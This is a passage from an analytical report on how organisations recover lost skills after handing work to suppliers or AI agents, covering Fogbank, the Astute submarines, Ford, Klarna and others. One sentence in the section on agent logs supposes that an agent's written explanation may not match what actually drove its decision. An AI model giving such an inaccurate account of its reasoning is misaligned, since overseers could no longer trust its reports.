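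Bringing work back from a human supplier need not be much harder after a long absence, because the supplier's staff have kept doing it. GM is better evidence for this than JPMorgan Chase, whose staff were away for too short a time to forget much. When GM began bringing its IT work back in-house, Electronic Data Systems (EDS) had been a separate company for 16 years, but GM could still hire thousands of people from the company that now owned EDS. If agents do the work instead, the number of people who remember it could fall each year.

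One possible advantage of agents over a supplier is that they can record every step they take. An insurer could have them write instructions for human handlers before switching them off, and those instructions might be more complete than a busy contractor's. Such instructions might have kept the Finnish accounting firm from missing a step, but they would help less with skills that people acquire only by practising.

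Leaving a skill with a human supplier also carries some risk. IBM lost some of JPMorgan Chase's former staff within two years, and it was known for moving work abroad, where a client might find it harder to hire people back. Suppliers can also adopt agents. For example, an insurer might outsource its claims to a contractor with fifty handlers and find, when it tries to bring the work back in-house, that the contractor now employs only five. Unless the contract specifies who or what will do the work, the insurer may lose the capacity without having decided to use agents.

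### Late adopters

The contrast is weaker if only some employers switch to agents. GM hired most of its new staff from places other than HP, so a company can bring work back in-house without the people who used to do it, as long as it can hire enough people who have been doing similar work elsewhere.

Some workers, firms and countries will probably adopt agents late. A small insurer may not want to rebuild its systems, or its customers may pay extra to speak to a person. A regulator may require people to make certain decisions, and agents save less money where wages are low. Employers in these situations would keep their workers practiced, much as HP and IBM did, although nobody would be paying the employers to maintain a reserve of skilled people.

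How much late adopters help depends on how many remain and how many other firms want to hire their staff. If 100 insurers each employed 60 handlers and 90 of the insurers switched to agents, the other ten would still have 600 handlers in full practice. A single insurer that wanted to replace 52 people would need to hire about 9% of those handlers, which might be possible at a higher salary. If only one insurer had kept its handlers, the same 52 people would be 87% of its staff of handlers. If ten insurers went back to human handlers at once, they would need 520 of the 600, so late adopters are a much better safeguard against one firm's mistake than against a fault that all agents share.

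Late adopters may be more useful as a source of teachers. An insurer that could hire only six experienced handlers might have each supervise eight or nine beginners, filling its 52 posts with people who have someone to ask. This would be slower than GM's return, but it would not require hiring most of another firm's staff. It works only if the late adopters have kept training people too. If their handlers are all close to retirement, the insurer has only a few years to hire them.

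The skill also has to be portable. GM could recruit programmers from almost any industry because databases work much the same way at a bank as at a carmaker. Claims handling depends more on national law, local garages and policy wording, so handlers from a country that adopted agents late might know how to question a suspicious estimate but not what the insurer owes. The accounting firm needed even more local knowledge. Few accountants elsewhere in the world would have known how to fill in a Finnish tax form, even if they still worked by hand.

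## Fogbank and the Astute submarines: restarting production after the experts had left

Late adopters can't help restore a lost skill if only one organization ever had it. The US government faced this problem when it tried to resume making Fogbank, a classified material used in some of its nuclear warheads. Britain had similar trouble with its Astute submarines, although it eventually brought in experienced people from an American builder. Both restarts ran late and over budget, and investigators blamed management as well as lost skill for both.

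### Making Fogbank again

The Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, stopped making Fogbank around 1990, after finishing the warheads that needed it. The government later dismantled the production line and left only a small pilot plant for test batches. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles, and needed Fogbank again.

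The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later investigated what went wrong. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the National Nuclear Security Administration had kept few records of how Fogbank was made, and almost all the staff who knew how to make it had retired or left.

The agency recognized this as one of the programme's biggest risks and made a sensible plan to open a new plant early enough for two years of practice, experiment in the pilot plant in the meantime, and consider a substitute that was easier to make. None of this went as intended. The new plant, the first at Y-12 in 30 years, opened about a year late, partly because of a dispute over safety rules that the manager of the W76 programme had no authority to settle. Work at the pilot plant stopped in 2003 when the agency moved the money to other warheads, and resumed only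 in 2004.

The agency had also rejected a substitute for Fogbank at the outset. Computer models could not yet show that one would work, and the Navy preferred a material that had been through nuclear tests. The agency was also confident that it could make Fogbank because it had done so before. In its own review of the earlier W87 warhead refurbishment, the agency warned that "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

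In March 2007 the agency found problems in its final batches of Fogbank. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year late. The problems cost $69 million, of which $22 million went on solving them, $23 million on developing a substitute after all, and $24 million on keeping the assembly plant in Texas on standby, which included keeping its technicians in practice. A figure of $92 million also circulates, but it counts the substitute twice. The $69 million, which excludes the cost of building the new plant, was about 2% of the expected cost of the W76 programme, which the agency put at $3.1 billion in 2009.

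### The impurity

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the W76's nuclear components, published its own account in 2009. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* relates that staff had reconstructed the process from historical records because most of the original workers were no longer available. The new process produced a purer material, which lacked an impurity the warhead needed.

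The original purification step had always left some of this impurity behind, and a later step depended on it. The original workers did not know that, so they never measured or controlled the impurity. The new team's methods removed more of it. The team also saw production failures like those the original scientists had noted, and nobody had yet identified the cause. Once investigators had traced the problem, the team worked out how much of the impurity the material needed, added it in a separate step and monitored it.

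Nobody at Y-12 had known about the impurity, so it isn't quite an example of lost tacit knowledge, though people often cite Fogbank as one. A retired expert might have recognized the failures sooner but could not have explained them. The old equipment and methods gave the right result by accident, and the agency lost that result when it replaced them. A monthly forgetting rate, like the ones economists estimated for shipyards, does not apply to the impurity because nobody had that knowledge to begin with.

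This also helps with the dispute over whether the agency had forgotten the recipe. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reproduces the agency's flat denial. The agency conceded only that retirements had made production harder to rebuild, and it described the new Fogbank as at least as good as the original. But GAO had concluded that the agency had lost the knowledge, and Los Alamos titled its article "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained". The agency may well have had a recipe, but it was not enough to make Fogbank in a different plant.

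After the restart, the agency understood the material better than the people who first made it. A company that returns work from AI agents to people might likewise learn why some of its old practices worked, though learning this way is expensive.

GAO put most of the blame on management, noting that the one-year delay in opening the plant almost exactly matched the warhead's one-year delay. The dates support this. The plant opened in about March 2006, and according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the agency had been making Fogbank successfully since spring 2008. The agency's estimate of two years to relearn the process was therefore about right. Staff had some practice from the pilot plant, but they also had to find an unknown impurity.

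Critics of the agency went further. A second article from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that poor planning mattered at least as much as the shortage of trained staff. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* concluded that restarting production had only needed "some emphasis". Both groups had a reason to play down the lost knowledge, because supporters of new warheads were using Fogbank to argue that the government could not keep the old ones going. "Some emphasis" understates the work, which took eight years and a new factory. However, Lewis (2009), in *Revisiting the W76-1 SLEP*, points out that a different part, not Fogbank, caused a later delay in delivering the warheads.

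### The Astute submarines

Britain built 26 nuclear submarines in about three decades, all but three of them at the shipyard in Barrow-in-Furness. The yard employed more than 13,000 people in those years. After the Cold War, orders dried up and the workforce fell to about 3,000. In a 2011 study of the Astute programme for Britain's Ministry of Defence, the American research organization RAND found that most of those who left were craftsmen, but that many designers and engineers had also retired or changed careers.

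How long the gap lasted depends on the job. Barrow was still working on the last of its Vanguard missile submarines when the government signed the Astute contract in March 1997, so the yard had not stopped building submarines altogether. But people there had not done some parts of the work for a very long time:

| Work | Time since the previous occasion |
|---|---|
| Designing a new class of submarine | Almost 20 years |
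| Testing the first boat of a class | About 17 years |
| Testing any nuclear submarine | About 10 years |
| Laying a submarine's keel | About 8 years |

The last row is worked out from the dates in RAND's chronology, and RAND gives the others directly. The tasks that come up least often had the longest gaps. A firm that keeps a few people on daily cases could have the same weakness. The motor insurer's eight remaining handlers settle claims every day, but perhaps none of them has ever set up a claims department or trained fifty beginners at once.

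The yard had taken on surface ships to fill the time, which kept some staff employed. But a supply ship is far simpler than a nuclear submarine, and the yard's remaining designers then had to divide their time between the two. Many suppliers had also left the business, so parts that the planners expected to reuse from older submarines were no longer available.

The ministry also lost much of its own expertise. It had once employed hundreds of engineers and designers on submarines and kept about 50 people at the yard to check the work. For Astute it kept four, because it believed a private contractor could manage the risks. It became clear only in August 2002 that the programme was more than three years late and several hundred million pounds over budget.

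In 2003 the ministry turned to Electric Boat, which builds submarines for the US Navy. About 100 of its designers and managers worked on Astute, around a dozen of them in Barrow and the rest in the United States over a secure data link. They adapted the design software, produced construction drawings, and taught the yard's workers to fit out sections of the hull upright instead of on their sides. One of them eventually directed the whole project at Barrow.

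Electric Boat was the equivalent of a late adopter, since American yards had kept designing submarines during the British gap. Its hundred people could not replace the 10,000 who had left Barrow, and they were useful mainly because they could design and teach. Even with their help, the first Astute was 57 months late, and by 2009 the contract was £1.35 billion, or 53%, over its original price, according to figures RAND took from the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog.

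### How much of the delay came from lost skill

A good part of the trouble behind those figures had causes other than the loss of the workforce, and one was software. Hansard (2003), the record of debates in Parliament, shows that Astute was the first British submarine to be designed with comprehensive use of computer-aided design, and that the contract assumed this would bring savings. It also records a defence minister saying in July 2003 that the ministry's share of the cost increase came directly from decisions it had taken with the company about this software.

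RAND treats the software as one large factor among several. Electric Boat, which had not lost its designers, also had to modify its design software extensively when it first adopted such a tool for submarines, so even a fully staffed yard would probably have struggled. Britain had few designers who knew the new tools, which made the problem worse.

The contract caused separate problems. The lead contractor, GEC-Marconi, had never designed a submarine, and its design team worked near London, a long way from the experienced designers in Barrow. Staff at the yard had knowledge that the bidders needed, but the bidding rules kept them from seeing the details of the winning bid until after the award, when they realized that the bidders had not understood how hard the job was. The contract also paid the yard partly by how much pipe and cable it had installed, and the yard installed pipe and cable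 before the design was complete, then had to rip some of it out. Part of the overrun had little to do with skill or software. In 2007 the price rose by £580 million because of inflation and mistaken assumptions about the yard's schedule.

RAND does not estimate how much each of these causes contributed to the overrun. It would be hard to separate their effects by looking at the recovery, because the ministry renegotiated the contract, increased its oversight and brought in Electric Boat in the same year. The 57 months and £1.35 billion are best read as upper limits on the damage from lost skill, which could be much smaller.

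The effect of lost skill is clearest in testing. RAND blames delays and mishaps after the 2007 launch on lost knowledge and the lack of a structured test programme. In one mishap, an oil pump failed and two turbine generators ran metal on metal. Workers at the Plymouth dockyard, who refuelled and repaired Britain's nuclear submarines, had relevant experience, but they worked for another company and nobody brought them into the testing.

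RAND faults the ministry for neither foreseeing the effect of the gap nor allowing for the cost of rebuilding the industry in its budget and schedule. It does not conclude that Britain should have kept building submarines it did not need. The National Audit Office's *The Major Projects Report 2013* (2014) records a £26 million fall in Astute's expected cost because the submarine industry had become more efficient, though this is small beside the earlier overrun. Not all of the cost increases after that overrun came from lost skill. According to the National Audit Office's *The Major Projects Report 2011*, central planning decisions, including one to delay the submarines, had for three years been the largest source of rising costs across the ministry's biggest projects.

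### Two unusual products

Neither case is typical. Warheads and nuclear submarines are rare, complicated and physical, and public auditors investigate when something goes wrong with them. A firm that restarts a process without trouble has no reason to publish anything about it. The same bias toward trouble exists within the cases. GAO examined Fogbank because it was one of the most serious technical problems in refurbishing two weapons, so the parts that factories made again without difficulty hardly appear in its report. There may also be an opposite bias, because a company that tries to restart a process and quietly gives up seldom attracts an auditor.

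Fogbank also had to meet an exceptional standard. The United States had stopped explosive nuclear tests, so the safest course was to match the old material. An insurer only needs to settle claims correctly, not exactly as it did ten years ago, and it will learn fairly soon from complaints if it is failing.

Sometimes an organization can avoid rebuilding a lost process. GAO describes how the same agency needed a plastic it no longer made for the B61 bomb. It tried to develop a replacement, which added $11 million to the cost, and failed. Then the military reviewed its needs and dropped a requirement from the 1960s, which allowed the agency to use plastic recovered from bombs it was taking apart. Identifying and removing the requirement took four years. An insurer that wants to bring back human handlers could save some trouble by first asking which of the old steps it still needs.

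### Would agents leave better records?

Written records can miss knowledge that a restart needs, because people record what they think is important. The workers who first made Fogbank had no reason to write about an impurity they did not know mattered. Even so, the usual advice after a difficult restart is to write more down. The U.S. Naval Institute (2012) recommended that submarine builders document good and bad lessons and the circumstances behind them. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) devoted an issue of its magazine to how it preserves and passes on weapons knowledge.

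An AI agent does not have to make that choice, because the software that runs it can save every message it sends, file it opens and payment it makes. After five years with agents, the motor insurer might have much better records than its sixty handlers ever kept. This is a good argument, especially for steps nobody thinks to mention, like the one the Finnish accountants missed. Office work is also easier to log than chemistry, because so much of it already happens on a computer.

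Even a complete log can fail to show what makes a process work. Suppose the insurer's agents request repair estimates at seven in the morning, only because an overnight software update finishes then. Garages reply before their first customers arrive. When human handlers take over, they send their requests at noon and wait two days for an answer. The log has the time of every request, but nobody could tell from it that the time mattered, because the agents never sent requests at noon.

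While the agents are still running, the insurer could find this out by sending just a few hundred requests at other times of day. It could also rerun old claims with one step missing to see whether the settlements change. The Fogbank team had only a pilot plant and old records to work with. An insurer that waits until its supplier has withdrawn the agent would be in a similar position. By then, it may also have had to delete some of the logs because they contain customers' personal details.

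A log also has to be turned into instructions before people can work from it. If each claim produces 40 entries, 1,200 claims a day produce 48,000. An advisory AI could condense them into a manual, but a person may be unable to carry out some of the steps. For example, an agent might compare a photograph of a dented door with the photographs from every earlier claim, but a handler who settles 20 claims in an eight-hour day has 24 minutes for each. An advisory AI could make the comparison for the handler, so this is less of a problem if people take the work back with AI advice than if they do so without it.

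Judgement is harder to recover. A log might record that an agent marked a collision as staged but not why, and the agent's written explanation may not match what led to the decision. Software teams could face a related problem with agent-written code, which shows what a program does but not always why.

Barrow's drawings are the closest evidence in these two cases on whether people could learn to work from an agent's detailed logs. The yard's craftsmen had worked from drawings with little detail and used their experience to decide how to build from them. The new design software produced drawings that also specified the steps. RAND found that the extra detail caused confusion and delay until the craftsmen learned to follow it and the designers adapted the drawings for them. This suggests that people can learn to use very detailed records, but that it takes time. However, the drawings were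 meant as instructions for builders, whereas an agent's log is only a record of what it did.

The insurer could test its records before it depends on them. It could give a manual made from the logs to a few people who have never settled a claim, have them settle 50 old claims without the agents, and see where they get stuck. The NNSA's review of the W87 similarly recommended demonstrating factory processes "early and often".

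## Ford, Klarna and other employers that brought people back

Y-12 and the Barrow shipyard restarted work after most of their experts had left. Employers that have changed their minds about AI have usually done so much sooner, after a few weeks to about three years. The two best-known cases are the carmaker Ford and the payments company Klarna, and both reversals were smaller than the headlines suggested.

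### Ford's 350 engineers

In June 2026, Ford executives told reporters that the company had relied too much on automated quality systems and had added about 350 experienced engineers over three years to correct this. Many headlines said Ford had "rehired" all of them. The OECD's *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures Lead to Recalls*, an AI-written entry in an AI incident database, adds that Ford had replaced its experienced engineers with AI.

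Ford's own accounts are more modest. Rosenholtz, in *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*, quotes a company statement that Ford added more than 350 specialists "through internal promotions or new talent", with no mention of rehiring. Ford (2026) says it hired roughly 300 veterans. Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*, reports that they included former Ford employees and people from suppliers, but gives no breakdown. If Ford's two totals describe the same group, about 50 people were promoted, and an unknown share of the other 300 were former employees.

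It is also unclear how many of the former employees had lost their jobs to AI. According to Moore's *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers to Improve AI, Vehicle Quality* (2026), Charles Poon, Ford's vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, said that many of the most experienced engineers had retired or left before their knowledge reached the AI systems. The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers after its AI got vehicle quality* (2026) describes Poon as vague about why they left and reports that Ford has shed about 5,300 salaried jobs since 2020. Some of the veterans may have left in those cuts. But Poon mainly regretted that Ford had given too little attention to its most knowledgeable engineers, a mistake a company can make without using AI.

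Ford used AI for two different jobs. On the assembly line, two camera systems check that workers have fitted the right interior trim and connected every cable. AiTriz uses live video and MAIVS uses smartphone pictures, according to MENA TECH's *Ford Uses Two Different AI Systems for Quality Control in Its Factories*. When a system finds a fault, it alerts the worker, who corrects it before the part moves on. In design, Ford fed its written requirements into AI tools and expected to get a high-quality product. Kavermann's *Ford moves to rehire veteran engineers after AI falls short on quality* quotes Poon calling that expectation a mistake.

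Ford seems to have been disappointed mostly with AI's work on design. The company has kept adding cameras, from about 900 in 2025 to more than 1,000 across 33 plants, while the veterans work mainly on designs. Requirements alone would not be enough for design work because they can leave out past failures. A requirement might state the pressure a hose has to withstand but not that a similar hose once wore through where it touched a bracket. If the engineers who remember that failure leave without telling anyone, neither the AI nor the junior staff can learn about it from the requirements.

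The veterans have no daily production duties. They run compulsory weekly design reviews to find parts that might fail, before the drawings reach a factory. They also teach younger engineers, reprogram Ford's AI tools and improve the tools' training data. This arrangement is close to human work with AI advice. But Ford had to change little to reach it, because it had never handed all car design to AI agents. Its engineering department was short of experience but still designing cars, whereas the hypothetical motor insurer would lack nearly all the people it needed.

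Rosenholtz suspects that Ford brought the veterans in temporarily to train their replacements, while Ford describes the arrangement as teaching "the next generation". When the veterans retire, Ford will still be able to review designs without AI if they have passed their knowledge on to younger engineers. If most of it has gone into the training data, Ford will have better tools but the same shortage of experienced people.

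### What Ford gained

Ford links the change to its result in a J.D. Power survey that asks new owners about problems in their first 90 days with a car. Ford ranked about 15th in 2023 and tenth in 2025. In 2026 it ranked first among mainstream brands, with 152 problems per 100 vehicles, 41 fewer than the year before.

The veteran engineers were not the only reason for Ford's improvement. Since 2023 Ford has also put engineering, manufacturing, supply and quality under one executive, replaced about two-thirds of the senior leaders in those areas, and brought suppliers into the design process earlier. It set up a 40-person team to check software and added more than 100,000 automated tests that use AI. The largest improvement was in infotainment (screens, sound and navigation), which Ford attributes to better software. The veterans' knowledge of mechanical problems, such as why hoses fail, probably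 contributed little to that improvement.

The financial benefit of the engineers' work is less clear. Rosenholtz credits them with saving "hundreds and hundreds of millions of dollars", a phrase from Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley. In Rogelberg's fuller quotation, Farley is talking about falling warranty and recall costs in general. Ford's press release, reprinted as Fox 13's *Ford ranks as the top mainstream brand*, reports that warranty costs fell in 2025 and should fall again in 2026. Whiston (2026), an outside analyst, broadly agreed in *Ford Earnings*, judging that Ford was doing a good job on the warranty and material costs it could control.

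At a hypothetical $200,000 a year each, 350 engineers would cost $70 million a year. If Ford saved $300 million and the engineers were responsible for a quarter of that, the $75 million would cover their pay. Ford has not published what it spent on recruiting the engineers or on the time they needed to settle in, so the cost of restoring the lost capacity can't be calculated from this case.

Ford's recall record has yet to improve. By late June 2026 it had issued 51 recalls that year, more than twice as many as any other carmaker, covering more than 11 million vehicles. Ford's chief operating officer, Kumar Galhotra, calls recalls a lagging indicator because they mostly concern older cars, and he expects them to fall as newer models replace those cars. That is reasonable, but the survey covers only the first three months of a car's life, so evidence on whether the design reviews prevent later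 failures will take years to arrive.

### Klarna's partial return

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, went further than Ford. In early 2024 it introduced an AI agent, a chatbot that could deal with requests such as refunds and returns itself. After the first month, Klarna announced that the agent had handled 2.3 million conversations and was doing the work of 700 full-time support workers.

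In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg News that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting human support staff again that year, and *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants* (Bussewitz, 2026), an Associated Press report, therefore lists it among the employers that reversed course. Klarna planned for the new staff to log on from home when they wanted work, much as Uber drivers do, so that customers could always reach a person if they asked for one.

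But the AI agent's share of the work did not shrink. In November 2025, six months after the interview, Siemiatkowski told investors that the agent was doing the work of 853 full-time support workers and had saved about $60 million (CXM, 2025). CXM, a customer-service publication, dates the earlier figure of 700 to the beginning of 2025, but Klarna had been using that figure since February 2024, so the growth to 853 may have taken nearly two years. Klarna calculated both figures itself by converting chats into workers, and they depend on how many chats a person would have handled and whether the agent solved the customer's problem.

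Klarna's total staff kept falling even as it recruited support staff. Entrepreneur's *Here’s How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half While Raising Pay* gives 5,527 employees in 2022 and about 2,907 in 2025, a drop of 47%. In February 2026 Klarna put the drop since the end of 2022 at 49%, which would leave about 2,800 people if both figures start from the same base.

Those totals are weak evidence about customer service, because many of the people who answered Klarna's customers worked for outside contractors and were never included in its headcount. Even if all 853 full-time equivalents had been Klarna's own employees, they would account for only about a third of the roughly 2,600 jobs that disappeared. Most of the reduction must have come from elsewhere in the company, including marketing and internal processes, where Klarna also used AI.

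Klarna shrank through a hiring freeze and ordinary resignations, and shared some of the savings by raising average pay by nearly 60%. This method avoids the bitterness of layoffs, but the company doesn't choose who leaves. The people other employers most want to hire may leave first, and they will have new jobs if Klarna ever needs them back. Higher pay, however, gives the remaining staff a reason to stay and would help Klarna recruit if it had to.

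Klarna made human support easier to reach but kept the AI agent for most conversations. It never lost its ability to serve customers without AI, because people were still answering some of them throughout. Those people had stayed in practice, like the support workers whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues observed during outages. Nobody has tested whether Klarna could find enough such workers to replace the AI agent entirely, which by the company's own figures would take more than 850 full-time staff.

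### Forty-five jobs at an Australian bank

The quickest reversal was at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot to talk to callers. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this and took the case to the national workplace tribunal. The union said calls were rising and the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones.

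In August the bank apologized and withdrew the cuts. It admitted that it had not properly considered everything relevant to whether it needed the jobs, and let the 45 workers choose whether to keep their roles, move to other roles in the bank, or leave.

The bank's own figure should perhaps have raised doubts earlier. A drop of 2,000 calls a week is about nine calls per working day for each of the 45 people. A support worker could take many more than that unless the calls were very long, so the bot had probably not freed up 45 people's time, even if calls had fallen as the bank said. The bank may have had other reasons for choosing 45.

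The bank lost almost no execution capacity. It reversed the cuts in about a month, too soon for anyone to forget how to answer customers, and it did not have to search for staff. The case is better evidence about how employers decide on cuts than about what it takes to undo them. It also shows the value of having someone outside management who can see what is happening. At the Finnish accounting firm, clients and the tax agency were the first to complain, and by then the errors were already in the accounts.

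### Coming back after three months

Syndio, an American company that sells pay-analysis software, rehired an employee three months after laying him off. *We laid him off. Then we hired him back* (Colacurcio, 2026), written by the head of the company, describes how Syndio eliminated several roles in May 2026 during a redesign around AI. One belonged to Jonathan Vidales, a labour economist who had worked there for five years. In August he applied for a newly opened job at Syndio and got it.

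Vidales is unlikely to have lost much skill in three months. Resignations the company had not planned for were a more serious loss. It had given some of the remaining employees more responsibility and a quota, assuming they would accept because jobs were scarce, but several of them quit within a few months. A firm will therefore overestimate its remaining capacity if it subtracts only the people it dismisses. The accounting firm's key user, who left soon after the firm dropped the software, is an earlier example.

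### What the surveys count

Stories like these are nicknamed "AI boomerang", and several companies have tried to measure how common they are. The staffing agency Robert Half surveyed hiring managers. The research and advisory firms Gartner and Forrester have issued forecasts, and Gartner has also surveyed customer-service leaders. Visier, which sells workforce analysis software, examined employment records. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) collects most of this research, and *Companies that made 'too deep' AI cuts warned of costly rehires* (Tilo, 2026) reports Gartner's latest forecast.

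| Source | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Half, April 2026 | 2,000 hiring managers | 29% had refilled roles they had eliminated |
| Gartner, October 2025 | 321 customer-service leaders | 20% had reduced staff because of AI |
| Forrester, late 2025 | Forecast | About half of layoffs attributed to AI will be quietly reversed |
| Gartner, September 2026 | Forecast | 30% of workers laid off because of AI will need to be rehired by 2029 |
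| Visier, November 2025 | Records of 2.4 million workers at 142 companies | Rehiring of former staff has risen |

Commentators quote Robert Half's 29% figure most often, but they describe it in different ways. TechSpot says companies rehired employees for exactly the same roles. Colacurcio says employers eliminated positions after adopting AI and later added them back. Bussewitz says managers had hired people to do the same or similar work. Only TechSpot's description implies that the same people returned. If someone new fills a restored position, the number of staff recovers, but the process knowledge of the person who left is still missing.

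The percentage also looks high if it refers to all employers. At least 29% of them would have had to cut jobs because of AI before refilling any, yet Gartner found that only 20% of customer-service leaders had cut staff, in a field where companies adopted AI early. Robert Half ran its survey about six months later and covered more kinds of work, which could explain part of the gap. Many managers may also have counted any vacancy they had closed and later reopened, whatever the reason. Robert Half earns fees when companies hire, so it has an interest in the finding.

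In explaining the rehiring, about 40% of the managers said that AI could not replace institutional knowledge, 38% had underestimated the need for people to check quality, and 35% were disappointed by the gains in productivity. Rehiring was most common in finance, at 44%, followed by human resources at 35% and technology at 32%. Betsy Summers, an analyst at Forrester, told Bussewitz that employers overlook work outside formal job descriptions, such as building trust within a team. Brooks Holtom, a management professor at Georgetown University, said companies do too little to understand their own workflows before they automate them. Both describe gaps in employers' knowledge of their own processes that existed before they adopted AI.

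The forecasts are opinions from companies that sell advice on the subject, not evidence of what has happened. Gartner's would also leave most of the cuts in place. Employers in the United States attributed 116,175 planned job cuts to AI in the first eight months of 2026, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. If 30% of those workers did need to be rehired, that would be about 35,000 people, and about 81,000 jobs would stay gone. Some of the cuts may have had little to do with AI, since "AI" is a more flattering explanation for a layoff than falling sales. Reversing those cuts would not show that the AI had failed.

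Employment records don't depend on what managers remember or choose to admit. Visier found that about 5% of laid-off workers eventually return to their former employer, a share that had been fairly steady since 2018 but had recently risen. The records don't separate layoffs caused by AI from other layoffs, and they miss companies that refill a post with somebody new. The 5% of workers is far below the 29% of managers in Robert Half's survey. The two figures are compatible, because a manager who refills one job out of 20 counts in full towards the 29%. But they suggest that even employers who reverse course bring back only a small share of the staff they let go.

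Nobody has good figures on what returning workers ask for. Lucy Beaumont, an executive at SHL, a British company that sells tests for job applicants, told Bussewitz that many people do not want to go back to an employer that laid them off. Those who would consider it want more money and want to know how AI will affect their chances of promotion, she said. Holtom, a professor, advises them to ask for a one-year renewable contract with a payment if the job ends early. Beaumont's impressions have no figures behind them, but they suggest that a former employee who still has the skill may not be available. Forrester expects many employers to avoid the problem by filling the jobs with cheaper workers abroad, who would have to learn the company's work from the beginning.

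### Employers that have kept their cuts

Reversals make better stories than cuts that last, so a list of well-known cases will overstate how often employers regret using AI. The list is also biased in the other direction because, as Beaumont points out, companies whose shareholders liked the layoffs have a reason to rehire quietly.

Klarna went back to recruiting support staff, but it still has about half as many employees as in 2022. Computer Weekly reports that the company's quarterly revenue rose from $433 million to $903 million between the third quarters of 2022 and 2025, while its workforce fell from about 5,500 to below 3,000. Klarna (2026) later reported second-quarter revenue of $1.042 billion, 27% more than a year earlier. According to Retail-News' *Payment* (2026), third-quarter revenue rose 12% year on year and the net loss narrowed. These results suggest that Klarna does not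 urgently need its former staff, although revenue is a poor measure of how well a company answers complaints.

Microsoft, Barclays and the supermarket chain Kroger announced AI-related cuts in 2026. None of them is among Bussewitz's examples of employers that reversed their cuts, but it is too soon to conclude that they won't. Klarna took more than a year to reverse its cuts, and Ford spent three years adding engineers. Bussewitz also notes that some of the 2026 cuts were meant to free up money for AI. An employer that cuts jobs for that reason may have no AI doing the work, so if it later needs the people back, the cause will be its budget rather than the software.

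As of late 2025, four out of five customer-service leaders in Gartner's survey had not reduced their staff because of AI, even though customer service is one of the easiest departments to automate. Their companies had no AI-related cuts to reverse, but their employees' skills would depend on how much of the work they still did themselves.

### Why going back was fairly easy

None of these employers had been without its people for long. The Australian bank reversed its decision within about a month, and Syndio within three months. Klarna had used its AI agent for 15 months but had people working alongside it throughout. Ford's veterans may have been away for longer, but those who came from suppliers had probably been working on car parts, and those who had retired had decades of experience. An organization that stops production completely still keeps most of its knowledge for over a year,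 even at the fairly high rate of forgetting that Benkard estimated for Lockheed, and none of these employers had stopped.

The AI had also fallen short, or at least managers thought so, which made it easier to bring people back. Poor results gave managers an early warning and a reason to spend money on people. Because the AI could not do everything, some staff had to keep doing the work, so they stayed in practice and could teach others. Bringing people back also improved the product. Ford, for example, could tell its shareholders that experienced engineers would reduce warranty costs.

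Suppose instead that the motor insurer's agents settle claims well for eight years, and the insurer then wants to stop using them because researchers have found that such agents can be dangerous. Complaints would have been rare, so nothing would have prompted the insurer to bring handlers back earlier. Its eight remaining handlers would have dealt with fewer cases each year as the agents improved, and few of the other 52 would still be available. Going back to human handlers would also make the service slower and more expensive, at least for a while, and an executive would have to justify the cost to shareholders who had seen nothing go wrong.

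If the agents were good, the insurer could keep them settling claims while it recruited and trained people, much as IBM kept JPMorgan Chase's systems running. It could also compare the new handlers' decisions with the agents'. Ford did not have this advantage, and the insurer would lose it if the danger was serious enough to justify stopping the agents immediately.

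## Software teams that hand coding to agents

Most of the employers that brought people back did so because AI had disappointed them. In software, agents work well enough that some companies have them write nearly all their code, so programming is a likely place to find early signs of lost execution capacity. But research on programmers' skills lags behind the tools, and most of it tested people using chatbots rather than agents.

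### How much code agents write

In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published a prospectus for its stock-market listing. Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September, and each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, according to *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026).

The prospectus does not define "contribution", and the two figures are consistent only if Claude's share was well above 90%. If output per engineer rose to 45 times its 2024 level and people wrote 10% of it, each engineer would have written four and a half times as much code by hand as in 2024, which is hard to believe. An engineer who still wrote the same amount by hand would account for only about 2% of that output.

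The amount of code is also a poor guide to its value. In October 2025, people discussed an earlier 90% claim on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, and disagreed about whether the code behind such a high share might be mostly low-value. One argued that programmers at good companies are responsible for the quality of whatever they add to the shared codebase, whoever wrote it.

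Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* that Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's research and development on models in August, up from none in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at the company that month.

The quality of the work has risen too. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, staff considered Claude's code somewhat worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly as good some months later. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the system and a little background. Claude found the cause and confirmed a fix in about two hours, which would normally take two or three days.

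Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct agents and review the results instead of writing code line by line. In a survey of its engineers and researchers, Anthropic found that they used Claude most often to fix errors and to learn about the company's code.

Few companies are likely to have handed as much of their coding to agents as one that makes them, but the practice is spreading. Anthropic reports that the share of projects with agent activity on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, more than doubled between late 2025 and spring 2026. People who use Claude Code, the company's coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, half a working week in which they could otherwise have been practising coding themselves.

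### Learning a new tool with and without AI

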